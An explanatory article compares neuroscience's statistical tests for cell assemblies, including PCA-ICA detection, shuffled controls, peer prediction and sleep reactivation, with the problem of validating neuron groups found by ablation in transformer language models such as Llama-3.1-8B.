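# Can neuroscience's tests for cell assemblies validate neuron groups in deep networks?

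## What is a cell assembly, and what would make a neuron group in a deep network a functional unit?

A cell assembly is a group of neurons in the brain that acts as a unit. Donald Hebb introduced the term in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), and neuroscientists have since developed several tests for whether neurons that fire together form such a group. Deep networks, the trained mathematical systems behind current language models, also contain units called neurons, and these too are active in recurring combinations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, want to know which combinations do a job together and which merely happen to be active at the same time. Whether the neuroscientists' tests can help them depends on what each test measures and how closely artificial neurons resemble cortical ones.

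### Hebb's proposal

Hebb started from the puzzle that surgeons could remove large pieces of human cortex outside the speech area with little or no change in intelligence-test scores. One patient had an IQ of 160 or higher after losing a prefrontal lobe. Hebb also needed to explain thought. People and animals often respond after a delay and are influenced by something other than the current stimulus, which a direct chain from sense organ to muscle cannot explain. Hebb therefore wanted a structure that could stay active for a while without a stimulus and survive the loss of some of its cells.

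The proposal rests on a learning rule. When cell A repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing cell B, some growth or metabolic change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. Hebb did not claim the rule was original. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) quotes a 1977 letter in which he called it a more operational statement of a widely held idea.

Under this rule, an assembly forms gradually. Suppose an animal looks at one corner of a triangle many times. Each look excites roughly the same scattered set of cells beyond the primary visual cortex. Every cortical cell connects to many others, so some cells in the set will be connected by chance, and because they fire at about the same time, those connections strengthen. Over time, cells whose timing does not fit drop out and others join. The resulting assembly is an irregular three-dimensional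 lattice in which activity can circulate. Hebb took the idea of circulating activity from the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had described closed chains of neurons. A single short loop would stop firing within about a hundredth of a second, but Hebb estimated that a lattice with many alternative routes could stay active for half a second to a second, which is about how long a single content of perception lasts.

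The alternative routes also explain why damage might have so little effect. Hebb suggested that if excitation can reach a point in the lattice from five directions, activity in any three of them might keep the whole lattice active. Later writers have developed this idea into a stronger property, which neuroscientists call pattern completion. The review *Controlling neuronal assemblies*, for instance, says that activity in a subset of the members can "ignite" the entire assembly.

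Assemblies could also combine. If an animal looked at the three corners of a triangle in quick succession, three corner assemblies would be active at once, and these would slowly grow into a further assembly for the triangle. Hebb held that this would be a new system with a changed membership, not just the three old assemblies connected together. He openly called all of this speculation and said that, as neurophysiology, the central chapters took too many steps without an experimental check. They also left out inhibition, the ability of some neurons to suppress others. Brown records that Hebb later proposed inhibitory circuits to switch an assembly off once it had served its function.

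### Ensembles and assemblies

Many neuroscientists now use a looser notion. *Neuronal ensembles* (Yuste, Cossart and Yakşi, 2024) defines an ensemble as a group of neurons with recurring patterns of coordinated activity. This definition does not mention connections between the members or effects on anything else. The report of a 2022 meeting on ensembles (TCCI, 2022) even describes them as non-Hebbian.

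Stricter definitions also include the wiring. In *A computational framework for memory engrams*, Gastaldi and Gerstner (2024) require the members of an assembly to respond together to related stimuli and to have strong connections among themselves. They concede that experimenters can hardly check these connections, since the members may be scattered across several brain areas. Other researchers require an assembly to have an effect on other neurons. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* groups neurons by synchronous firing but avoids calling the groups assemblies, partly because the recordings did not include the neurons that might respond to them. In *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025) call an assembly a "candidate" until they have shown that neurons elsewhere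 respond to it. "Candidate" is a useful word for any group that researchers have identified only by its joint activity.

Neurons can fire together without being densely connected, even in a model built to produce assemblies. Hoff, Soroka and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of Artificial Neural Assemblies by Biologically Plausible Inhibition Mechanisms*, simulated areas of 1,000 neurons with random connections and a Hebbian learning rule. They accepted a group as an assembly only if the same neurons kept firing from one step to the next and the group had a higher density of connections than its surroundings. Density is the number of connections within a group of *n* neurons divided by the number possible, *n*(*n* − 1). The firing stabilized in every simulation, but some of the resulting groups had fewer connections than the area average, and some consisted of only one or two neurons.

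In real cortex, wiring and joint firing are at least related. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, within and across layers and areas, including through feedback connections. But in the simulated cortex of *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, the structural features that the team examined removed only up to 30%, 22% and 10% of the uncertainty about whether a given neuron belonged to an assembly. Much joint firing must therefore have other sources, such as shared input, since two unconnected neurons will fire together if the same third neuron drives both.

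### Neurons in a deep network

An artificial neuron is a calculation that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5. The function's output is called the neuron's activation. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

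Language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the running state, for each token. Each layer changes this state in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. Each MLP neuron computes an activation *a* from the state *h* and adds a fixed vector *v*, multiplied by *a*, to the state. The whole block therefore replaces *h* with *h* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, with one term for each neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

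In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336).

This design has no equivalent of Hebb's lattice. Cortical neurons excite one another in loops, whereas the MLP neurons in one layer have no connections to each other, so activity in some of them cannot set off the rest. A neuron in an early layer can affect neurons in later layers by changing the running state, but later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model computes its next token. The only loop is through the text, when the model adds the new token and processes the longer text.

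Cell assemblies and deep networks also acquire their weights differently. In the model of Hoff and colleagues, the weight *w* of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* becomes *w*(1 + *β*) whenever *j* fires just after *i*. With *β* at 0.01, the connection strengthens by one per cent each time, regardless of the effect on the rest of the system. Developers train deep networks by gradient descent, which measures the error in the network's final output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, so joint activity alone does not strengthen a connection. For a simple layer, the weight between *i* and *j* changes by −*η* × *xᵢ* × *δⱼ*, where *η* is a small step size, *xᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, and *δⱼ* is the rate at which the error would grow if the input to neuron *j* grew.

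Gradient descent can still produce neurons that work together. If two neurons in the same layer both add vectors that make the correct next word more likely, training adjusts their weights using the same error and can fit them to each other without any connection between them. Such a pair can therefore be a unit only through its combined effect on the running state and later layers.

### Removing neurons and measuring the result

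One advantage of studying deep networks is that researchers can switch off any neurons they choose. In this procedure, called ablation, they set the chosen activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. Neuroscientists are far from being able to do this in the brain, as Pompili and colleagues explain. Genetic methods can make particular types of cell sensitive to light, but not an arbitrary list of neurons, and the imaging systems that can aim light at chosen cells are too slow to detect an assembly as it becomes active.

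Researchers measure the damage by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after it. For example, a model might have a three-word vocabulary and be given a sentence that begins "She ate an".

| Next word | Intact model | Without group X | Without group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| orange | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| pear | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum over all words of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a word's original probability and *q* is its new one. For group X this gives 0.877 + 0.139 − 0.195, or about 0.82, and for group Y it gives about 0.007. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the new probability of a word that was likely under the intact model approaches zero.

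A group is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the output substantially. It is sufficient if the output stays about the same when the group is kept and its peers are removed. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama, that makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons mostly had an effect close to zero. When the researchers instead kept the six, along with four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed every other MLP neuron in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The group is sufficient only in a narrow sense, because attention and the other 26 layers still worked normally.

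### Four claims about a group

Interpretability researchers commonly find out what a neuron or group responds to by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Labels are easy to produce this way, because someone who reads twenty passages that strongly activate an arbitrary cluster of neurons will often find something they share, such as a legal tone or a mention of dates. A label like "legal language group" can then seem like a discovery even if the model predicts legal text just as well without the cluster. The choice of unit matters because, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), an analysis with wrong assumptions about a network's basic units is doomed from the outset. Groups have also had less attention than single units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*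 (2026) reports that existing methods for tracing what units contribute to an output did not cover how groups of them act together.

Anyone who says that a neuron group is real may be making any of four claims:

1. Its members are active together more often than chance predicts.
2. The same grouping appears again in new data.
3. The group has an effect that its members lack singly.
4. That effect is specific to one function.

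A test for cell assemblies must first estimate how often neurons would be active together by chance. If one neuron is active on 10% of inputs and another on 20%, they will both be active on about 200 of every 10,000 inputs even if they are unrelated. Sleep rhythms create a subtler problem because they raise and lower the firing of all neurons at once. Pompili and colleagues, who recorded from sleeping rats, controlled for this by shuffling which neuron had emitted each spike. This preserved the overall rise and fall in firing but removed any coordination between particular neurons, and virtually no candidate assemblies remained in the shuffled data.

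To test for recurrence, they divided the recordings into two sets of random time intervals and searched each set separately for assemblies. The assemblies from the two sets matched significantly in 99% of cases. *Hebb's Vision*, a study of mouse visual cortex, compared assemblies with random groups of the same size and found that the assemblies responded more reliably when the mice saw the same film again. These results are good evidence that a pattern of activity is stable, but a shared input would make it just as stable, and neurons that share an input need not contribute to a common result.

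Evidence of a joint effect has to come from outside the group. Pompili and colleagues found that neurons in a connected brain area responded more strongly when two members each fired once, close together in time, than when one member fired twice. The six "an" neurons in Llama have a joint effect in a weaker sense. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several disrupts the prediction, which Shilov and colleagues describe as redundant voting. This effect is visible only at the level of the group, yet it could arise from contributions that simply add up, whereas Hebb's triangle assembly was supposed to be more than the sum of its members' contributions.

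A group can also have a large effect without having a specific function. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the most important in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing a few of these might well disrupt predictions on many unrelated subjects, and a researcher who tested only arithmetic would then mistake them for an arithmetic group. The "an" group looks much more specific, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency ended in "an".

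## How do neuroscientists find cell assemblies in recorded activity?

A recording of brain activity is, at its simplest, a list of the times when each neuron fired a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons send to one another. The list doesn't show which neurons belong together. To find candidate assemblies, neuroscientists most often combine two statistical techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates how many groups of neurons fire together more than expected by chance, and independent component analysis (ICA) helps identify the neurons in each group.

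### From spikes to correlations

Researchers first divide the recording into short time bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin. The bin width determines which spikes count as simultaneous. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, favor bins of up to 30 milliseconds (ms), partly because a neuron in the waking cortex adds up its inputs over roughly 10 to 30 ms. Pompili and colleagues used 15 ms. Abbaspoor, Aljishi and Hoffman (2026), in *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques*, used 50 ms, which was long enough to contain most ripples, the short bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus.

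Researchers then z-score the spike counts to put all neurons on the same scale. They subtract each neuron's average count from its count in each bin and divide the difference by the standard deviation of that neuron's counts. A neuron that averages 0.2 spikes per bin, with a standard deviation of 0.4, scores 2 in a bin where it fires once. Without this step, the busiest neurons would dominate the result.

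The scores form a table *Z* with a row for each of the *N* neurons and a column for each of the *B* bins. Multiplying the table by its transpose and dividing by *B* gives the correlation matrix, *C* = *ZZ*ᵀ/*B*. The entry for neurons *i* and *j* is their ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Which patterns exceed chance?

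PCA gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted scores in each bin. The weights maximize the variance of this sum across bins, provided their squares add up to 1. These weights are the first principal component, and the variance of the sum is its eigenvalue. Each later component maximizes the variance in the same way, but its weights must also be at right angles to those of all earlier components. There are as many components as neurons, and their eigenvalues average 1.

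If the neurons were independent and the recording endless, every eigenvalue would be 1. In a finite recording some neurons correlate by luck, and the first few components pick up these accidents. A result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the largest eigenvalue to expect from independent neurons:

*λ*max = (1 + √(*N*/*B*))²

Suppose a recording has 100 neurons and 10,000 bins of 20 ms, or 200 seconds in total. Then √(*N*/*B*) is 0.1 and the bound is 1.1², or 1.21. Suppose also that *k* of the neurons form a group in which every pair has a correlation of *r*, and that all other correlations are zero. The component for this group gives each member the same weight, 1/√*k*, and its eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. For eight neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.1, the eigenvalue is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, well above the bound, so the method finds the group. For three neurons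 with the same correlations, the eigenvalue is only 1.2, so a strict comparison with the bound misses the group.

In practice, an eigenvalue this close to the bound may still exceed it, because chance correlations with the other 97 neurons raise the measured value slightly. A recording four times as long lowers the bound to 1.10, and the eigenvalue for the group of three then exceeds it.

Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues tested how well the number of eigenvalues above the bound matches the number of real groups. They simulated 40 neurons that fired on average once per bin, and planted up to ten groups of four whose members became active together in 0.5% of 8,000 bins. When the members fired at least five times as fast as usual in those bins, this count equaled the number of groups. When activations were weaker, the method undercounted the groups. They also found that the bound is reliable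 only if the recording has more bins than neurons.

### Unmixing the groups

A component above the bound can mix several assemblies, because principal components must be at right angles to one another and assemblies that share neurons are not. If two equally strong assemblies overlap and become active at different times, the first component will be roughly their sum and the second will be their difference. In one simulation by Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues, two groups of five neurons had two neurons in common, and neither component followed the activity of a single group.

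ICA addresses this by keeping only the components above the bound and recombining them until their time courses are as independent as possible. Independence is a stricter requirement than zero correlation, and it allows groups to share members. In *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations*, Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort (2013) used simulated spike trains to compare three methods based on PCA and ICA, and combined some of their features into a modified framework.

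Each recombined component has a weight for every neuron, and researchers must decide how large a weight makes a neuron a member. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* applied this kind of rule to principal components, requiring a weight more than two standard deviations above the mean. Pompili and colleagues instead used Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that best separates the weights into a high group and a low group. They also discarded components whose members had weights of opposite signs, because such a component can score highly when some members are active and others are silent.

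The last step is to track each assembly over time. For weights *w* and scores *z*, the activation strength in a bin is the sum of *wᵢwⱼzᵢzⱼ* over all ordered pairs of different neurons. Neurons are not paired with themselves, so one very active cell cannot produce a high strength by itself. For example, an assembly might have three members with equal weights of 1/√3. If two of them score 3 and the third is at its average of 0, the strength is 2 × ⅓ × 3 × 3 = 6. If one scores 6 and the other two are at their average, the strength is zero.

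A pattern fitted to one stretch of a recording tends to look strongest in that stretch, so Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues advise against comparing its strength there with its strength at other times. A study of whether an assembly returns in sleep, for example, needs to compare two periods that weren't used to define it.

### Methods that group moments or allow delays

PCA-ICA does not detect the order in which neurons fire. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, which used the method with 20 ms bins, describes the detected groups as neurons whose activity rises and falls together within a fixed window, as opposed to neurons that fire in sequence. If neuron B reliably fires 100 ms after neuron A, the two spikes fall in different bins and contribute nothing to the correlation.

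Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, devised a method for such cases. For each pair of neurons, A and B, it counts how often B fires a given time after A and subtracts how often B fires the same time before A. A slow rise in both firing rates adds about equally to the two counts, so the subtraction removes it but leaves any real tendency for B to follow A. For neurons that fire in the same time bin, the method subtracts the count at a short delay instead. It then merges significant pairs into larger groups and repeats the search with different bin widths. The method would miss a sequence that occurs equally often forwards and backwards with identical delays, because the two counts would be equal.

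The method wrongly assigned only about 0.5% of neurons in simulated recordings with five kinds of planted assembly, which ranged from exact synchrony to broad joint changes in firing rate. In rats, assemblies in the entorhinal cortex typically had a precision of about 15 to 50 ms, while those in the anterior cingulate cortex were mostly joint rate changes over 120 to 700 ms. A study that used only 20 ms bins could therefore miss much of the joint activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

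Another family of methods groups moments in time instead of neurons. In similarity graph clustering, each time bin with a lot of activity becomes a point in a graph, and the algorithm links bins in which similar sets of neurons were active. It then divides the graph into clusters and averages the activity within each cluster to find which neurons were typically active. A neuron can belong to several groups because it can be active in several clusters of time bins.

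*Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) compared eight algorithms, including this one. Calcium imaging covers many neurons but blurs their timing, because the fluorescent signal it records brightens when a neuron fires and fades over about a second. The researchers simulated an hour of such data, typically from 469 neurons with ten planted assemblies of about 16 neurons each. Graph clustering and ICA recovered the planted groups well across a wide range of conditions. Some of the other algorithms reported too many groups, and two of these did worse as the number of recorded neurons grew.

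The algorithms agreed much less on real data. The team showed a zebrafish larva small spots at 11 positions and recorded 160 neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area. They expected 8 to 11 assemblies, because three positions produced weak and overlapping responses. Graph clustering found 8, the standard form of ICA found 5, and the other algorithms found from 1 to 27. Graph clustering came closest to the expected groups, but it took 10 to 1,000 times as long to run as the others.

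Herzog, Morales and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks*, also clustered moments. They compared their algorithm with an older one based on singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. In a simulation of 300 neurons with 12 planted groups, their algorithm found the right number of groups when given about 1,000 time bins or more, while the older one found too few. The simulation may have favored the new algorithm, because at most one group could be active in any bin, which suits a method that assigns each bin to a single cluster, and because the older algorithm ran on its default settings.

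These comparisons all test whether an algorithm can recover co-activation that researchers built into the data. In the simulations by Mölter and colleagues and by Herzog and colleagues, a group "activates" because the program makes its members fire at the same time. The simulated neurons do not excite one another, so even a perfect score is no evidence that an algorithm can recognize Hebb's kind of assembly.

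### Shuffled controls

The Marchenko–Pastur bound assumes that each neuron's activity in one bin is unrelated to its activity in the next. Calcium signals violate this badly because they fade slowly. Two unrelated neurons that each brighten once in the same minute will overlap for many bins, so the data contain more large accidental correlations than the bound allows. Mölter and colleagues tested one PCA-based algorithm with the bound and with a threshold taken from scrambled data. The algorithm tended to report too many assemblies with the bound but usually performed well with the scrambled-data threshold.

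The team scrambled the data with a circular shift, sliding each neuron's record along by a different random amount and moving whatever ran off the end back to the start. Each neuron kept its own rate and slow fading, but its timing relative to the others became random. The team repeated this 500 times to measure how large the eigenvalues get by chance, and accepted only eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of those chance values.

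Other ways of scrambling preserve other features of the data, and a group that exceeds one control may not exceed another.

| What the researcher scrambles | What stays the same | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The start time of each neuron's record (circular shift) | Each neuron's own rate and rhythm | All coordination between neurons, including shared changes in arousal |
| Which neuron fired each spike | The total activity at every moment | The tendency of particular neurons to fire together |
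| The time of each spike, by one bin only | Changes that last much longer than a bin | Exact coincidences |

Choosing a control involves judgment. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a simulation study, shifted spikes by one time bin to decide which moments had unusually high activity, and describes this control as rather strict. A later study in simulated cortex, *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, let spikes move by any amount. The simulated cortex's responses to repeated patterns were more variable, and the team wanted a lower threshold to avoid missing assemblies. That is reasonable, but it means the number of assemblies found in such studies depends partly on how many the researchers were prepared to miss.

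Shuffling can also help set a minimum size for assemblies. *E-Cannula reveals anatomical diversity in sharp-wave ripples* grouped hippocampal neurons by how often they were active in the same ripples. Clustering shuffled data the same way also produced many small "assemblies", so the researchers discarded any group in the real data that was smaller than the 99th percentile of group sizes in the shuffled data.

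### Predicting a neuron from its peers

A group might pass these tests because a few of its members are closely related while the rest contribute little. Peer prediction checks the members one at a time. Pompili and colleagues used half of the recording to fit a regression that predicted one member's activity from that of all the others, and measured its error on the other half. They then shuffled the predictions in time, so that they no longer lined up with the neuron's real activity, and measured the error again. The gain is

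*g* = *e*shuffled/*e* − 1

where *e* is the median error of the real predictions. If the error is 0.8 with the correct timing and 1.0 after shuffling, the gain is 0.25. A gain of zero means that the other members carry no usable information about this one.

In the team's recordings from two connected brain areas, the gains were significantly above chance in both. The team also detected the same groups in two halves of the data, which guards against a different error, that of finding groups that fit only chance patterns in one sample. But both halves were random mixtures of intervals from the same sleep session, so anything that affected the neurons throughout the session would be present in both. Peer prediction has a similar limit, because a shared influence can let neurons predict each other, just as the temperature of a room lets one thermometer's reading predict another's.

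### Arousal and slow drift

An animal's arousal can raise or lower the activity of most of its neurons at once. This can produce a large eigenvalue even if each pair of neurons is only slightly correlated. Suppose arousal gives every pair among 100 neurons a correlation of 0.01. With 10,000 bins, chance routinely produces correlations of that size, so no single pair would look unusual. But because the pattern covers all 100 neurons, its eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, larger than the 1.7 of the eight-neuron group.

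A circular shift doesn't control for shared arousal, because it removes the arousal effect from the control but leaves it in the real data, so the real data will look significant. Shuffling which neuron fired each spike, as Pompili and colleagues did, is better because activity in the control then also rises and falls with arousal. But the shuffle spreads the rise over all the neurons, so if arousal mainly affected one type of cell, neurons of that type could still look like an assembly.

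Slow drift in firing rates causes similar trouble. Suppose 20 unrelated neurons each fire about 5 times per second in the first half of a recording and 15 times per second in the second half, perhaps because the animal has become more engaged in its task. In 20 ms bins, each pair has a correlation of about 0.05, even though the neurons fire independently within each half. The largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is then about 1.9. Wider bins raise the correlation, to about 0.33 at 200 ms, because they average out the random timing of the spikes but not the drift.

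Russo and Durstewitz's subtraction removes most of this when the drift is slower than the delays under study, but researchers must still decide what counts as drift. In one of their simulations, two neurons fired independently except that both followed the same rhythm. The method detected no relationship in bins of up to about 30 ms but did detect one in bins wider than 50 ms. Russo and Durstewitz accept that whether such a pattern is an assembly or a nuisance depends on the timescale and the research question.

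Drift can also be a real change in the assembly. PCA-ICA produces one fixed set of weights for the whole period analyzed, so if neurons gradually leave a group and others join, the weights are only a compromise between the earlier and later memberships. In macaques, Abbaspoor and colleagues found assemblies whose activation strength changed steadily over a session. Electrode movement could in principle cause this too, but during the task, assemblies linked to sequences the monkeys had learned weeks earlier drifted less than those linked to new sequences. The team recorded both kinds in the same sessions, so a recording fault would have had to affect them unequally to produce this difference.

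### The same correlations from different causes

Shared input is harder to exclude than arousal or drift, because it can be as fast and as selective as any assembly. Consider again the eight neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.1. There are at least two simple ways to produce them:

- **Shared input.** The eight neurons have no connections to each other. An outside source drives all of them equally and accounts for 10% of the variance in each neuron's activity. The other 90% is independent.
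- **Mutual excitation.** There is no outside source. Each neuron has its own independent fluctuations and adds about 3.5% of the activity of each of the other seven to its own.

Both arrangements give the same correlation matrix, so they also give the same eigenvalue of 1.7 and the same equal weights. ICA uses more information than the matrix contains, but if all the fluctuations follow a bell curve, every other statistic of the binned activity is identical too. Shuffled controls and peer prediction would also give the same results in both cases, even though only the second group resembles what Hebb described.

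A consistent delay between two neurons' spikes suggests that one excites the other but does not prove it. If neuron B tends to fire 2 ms after neuron A, a third neuron may instead excite both, reaching A by a slightly shorter route.

Herzog and colleagues switched a light on and off above a patch of mouse retina and found ten groups among 319 cells that send signals to the brain. Most groups were more active in either light or darkness, and one large group was active only when the light came on. The light is an obvious shared cause of the activity within each group, but they suggest the groups may still be functional units, because a group often responded more selectively than its members did. Many of those members reacted both when the light came on and when it went off. However, overlapping membership could produce the same result, and the cells in these groups belonged to an average of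 2.7 groups each. A cell that reacts to both events will join one group at the first and another at the second, so each group will look more selective than the cell itself.

Experimenters can account for input that they control. One common check is to compare neuron A's response in one presentation of a stimulus with neuron B's response in a different presentation. Any correlation that remains must come from the stimulus, since the two responses happened at different times. This check doesn't account for input from unrecorded neurons elsewhere in the brain, which supply most of a cortical neuron's input.

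To distinguish the two arrangements, an experimenter has to change the neurons' activity directly. Driving two of the eight neurons should raise the activity of the other six if the neurons excite one another, but not if they only share an input. Driving the whole group instead tests whether the neurons have an effect when they fire together, which they could have without being connected to one another. According to Carrillo-Reid and Calderon (2022), in *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, the strongest evidence that researchers have identified the right ensemble is that reactivating it produces a learned behavior and reactivating other ensembles does not.

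## What does the reactivation of an assembly show?

Researchers can either observe the reactivation of a group of neurons or cause it. In observed reactivation, they record the group's pattern of activity as it returns by itself, for example while an animal sleeps. This can show that the pattern outlasts the situation in which it first appeared, but not that it has any effect. In forced reactivation, they switch neurons on, usually with light, and observe the effects. This can show that those neurons affect behavior, but the activity that the light produces may differ from the group's original activity.

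### Sleep after a task

The earliest evidence concerned single neurons. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The review *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* describes how Pavlides and Winson, in 1989, let animals run through the spots where some place cells fired but kept them away from the spots of others. Cells that had been active during the run were more active in later sleep. This could mean that a recently active cell stays excitable for a while, whatever the other cells do.

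Wilson and McNaughton (1994) tested whether combinations of cells also become active again. In three rats, they simultaneously recorded 49, 74 and 69 cells in CA1, an area of the hippocampus. Each rat slept, ran for food and slept again, spending about 20 minutes on each. For every pair of cells, they measured how strongly the two tended to fire within 100 ms of each other. They counted two place cells as overlapping if the spots where they fired most were less than 16 cm apart.

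Cells that were active in overlapping places fired together during the run, because the rat passed through both spots at about the same time. These pairs were also more correlated in the second sleep than in the first. Pairs that had been active in different places had the same average firing rates but showed no such increase, so excitability alone cannot explain the result. The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, the time it took to fall to roughly 37% of its starting size. That time constant is a rough estimate, because the researchers fitted the curve to only three points.

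The result fits Hebb's idea that cells strengthen their connections by firing together, but the strengthening may have happened outside CA1. CA1 cells have few direct connections to one another, so Wilson and McNaughton thought the new correlations probably came from changes in shared inputs, such as those from the neighboring area CA3, whose cells are heavily interconnected. If so, an assembly in another area was driving the group in CA1.

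### Explained variance

Many later studies use a measure that includes every recorded pair and does not depend on place. For each of three periods (before, during and after the task), researchers calculate the correlation between the two neurons in each pair. With 50 neurons, this gives three lists of 1,225 correlations each. They then correlate the lists. A high correlation between the task and post-task lists, written r(task,post), means that pairs that were strongly correlated during the task also tended to be strongly correlated afterwards.

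Some of that similarity may be older than the task, so the measure, called explained variance (EV), removes whatever the first list can account for:

EV = [(r(task,post) − r(task,pre) × r(pre,post)) / √((1 − r(task,pre)²)(1 − r(pre,post)²))]²

Suppose r(task,post) is 0.5, r(task,pre) is 0.3 and r(pre,post) is 0.4. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 and the denominator is √(0.91 × 0.84), or 0.874. Their ratio squared is about 0.19, so the task correlations account for about 19% of the variation in the post-task correlations that the pre-task correlations leave unexplained. Without correcting for the pre-task correlations, the figure would be 0.5², or 25%.

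As a control, researchers swap the "pre" and "post" periods. In the example, this gives (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4)² / (0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.016. If the task left no trace, the original and swapped values should be about the same. But *Offline orbitofrontal cortex reactivation depends on recency of place-reward changes* points out that they are not independent. Both come from the same three correlations, and when one value is high, the other tends to be low.

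In real recordings the gap can be much narrower. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* reports these averages from rats, for neurons in CA1 and in the striatum, an area involved in learning from reward:

| Location of the two neurons | Explained variance | With pre and post swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Both in CA1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Both in the striatum | 0.32 | 0.10 |
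| One in each | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The difference within the striatum is clear, but the one within CA1 only just passed a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04).

Unlike a simple comparison of averages, explained variance does not change if all pairs become more correlated by the same amount, as they might when the animal is drowsy. But it describes the whole recording and cannot identify which group of neurons returned.

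### Assemblies in sleeping macaques

To follow particular groups, researchers can take an assembly's weights from the task and calculate its activation strength during sleep. Abbaspoor and colleagues did this in two macaques over 35 sessions, with 31 to 273 neurons per session. The monkeys moved freely in an enclosure with touch screens. In one corner they worked through four screens in a fixed order, and on each they had to touch the correct one of four objects. In the opposite corner they did the same with a different sequence. On the first day, one sequence was new, and the other was an "old" one that the monkeys had learned two to nine weeks earlier and had not seen since. On the second day they repeated both, and the team now called the new one "recent". The team also recorded the monkeys' sleep the night after each session.

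Assemblies linked to all three kinds of sequence reactivated during sleep, mostly during ripples. Those linked to old and recent sequences reactivated more strongly and more often than those linked to new ones. They also had somewhat more members, which might explain part of the difference in strength. If every pair of members has a correlation of *r* and all *k* members have equal weights, the average activation strength is (*k* − 1)*r*. When *r* is 0.1, the average strength is 0.4 for five members and 0.5 for six.

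Assemblies linked to new sequences and those linked to old ones both reactivated more strongly when their own sequence was the last one the monkey performed before sleep. This result is harder to explain by size. A fixed background pattern would not depend on the order of the day's tasks.

The team tested reactivation against two shuffled controls, each generated 5,000 times. In the first, they shuffled the intervals between each neuron's spikes, which also destroyed any rise in activity that the neurons shared. The second control is stricter because it preserves those shared rises. In it, they left the spikes unchanged and exchanged each neuron's weights among the assemblies.

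### Patterns that were there before

A pattern that is reactivated after a task may have existed before it, so reactivation alone doesn't prove that the task created the pattern. Some researchers report "preplay", in which hippocampal neurons fire during sleep in an order that matches their later activity in a place the animal has not yet visited. Something similar may happen outside the hippocampus. *Activity Subspaces in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Distinguish States of the World* compared activity during the trials of a task with activity in sleep before and after training. Reactivation in the two sleep periods was strongly correlated, so trial patterns that were prominent in sleep after training tended to be prominent in sleep before it too.

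Explained variance handles the simplest version of this problem. Suppose that r(task,pre) and r(task,post) are both 0.5 and that r(pre,post) is 0.8. The task correlations seem to explain 25% of the variation in the later sleep correlations, but explained variance, which controls for the pre-task correlations, is only about 0.04. Swapping the pre and post periods gives the same value, so there is no sign that the task changed anything.

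Studies without a recording from before the experience cannot make this correction. Abbaspoor and colleagues did not look for assemblies immediately before the task and make no claim about whether the assemblies already existed. Comparing different neurons is a weaker substitute. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* studied neurons in people that respond to particular concepts, such as a familiar person. After participants learned a story, pairs of hippocampal neurons that responded to its contents had an average correlation of 0.039 in slow-wave sleep, compared with 0.018 for pairs that had similar firing rates but did not respond to the story. The difference links the activity during sleep to the story's contents, but concept neurons might have been more correlated than other neurons anyway.

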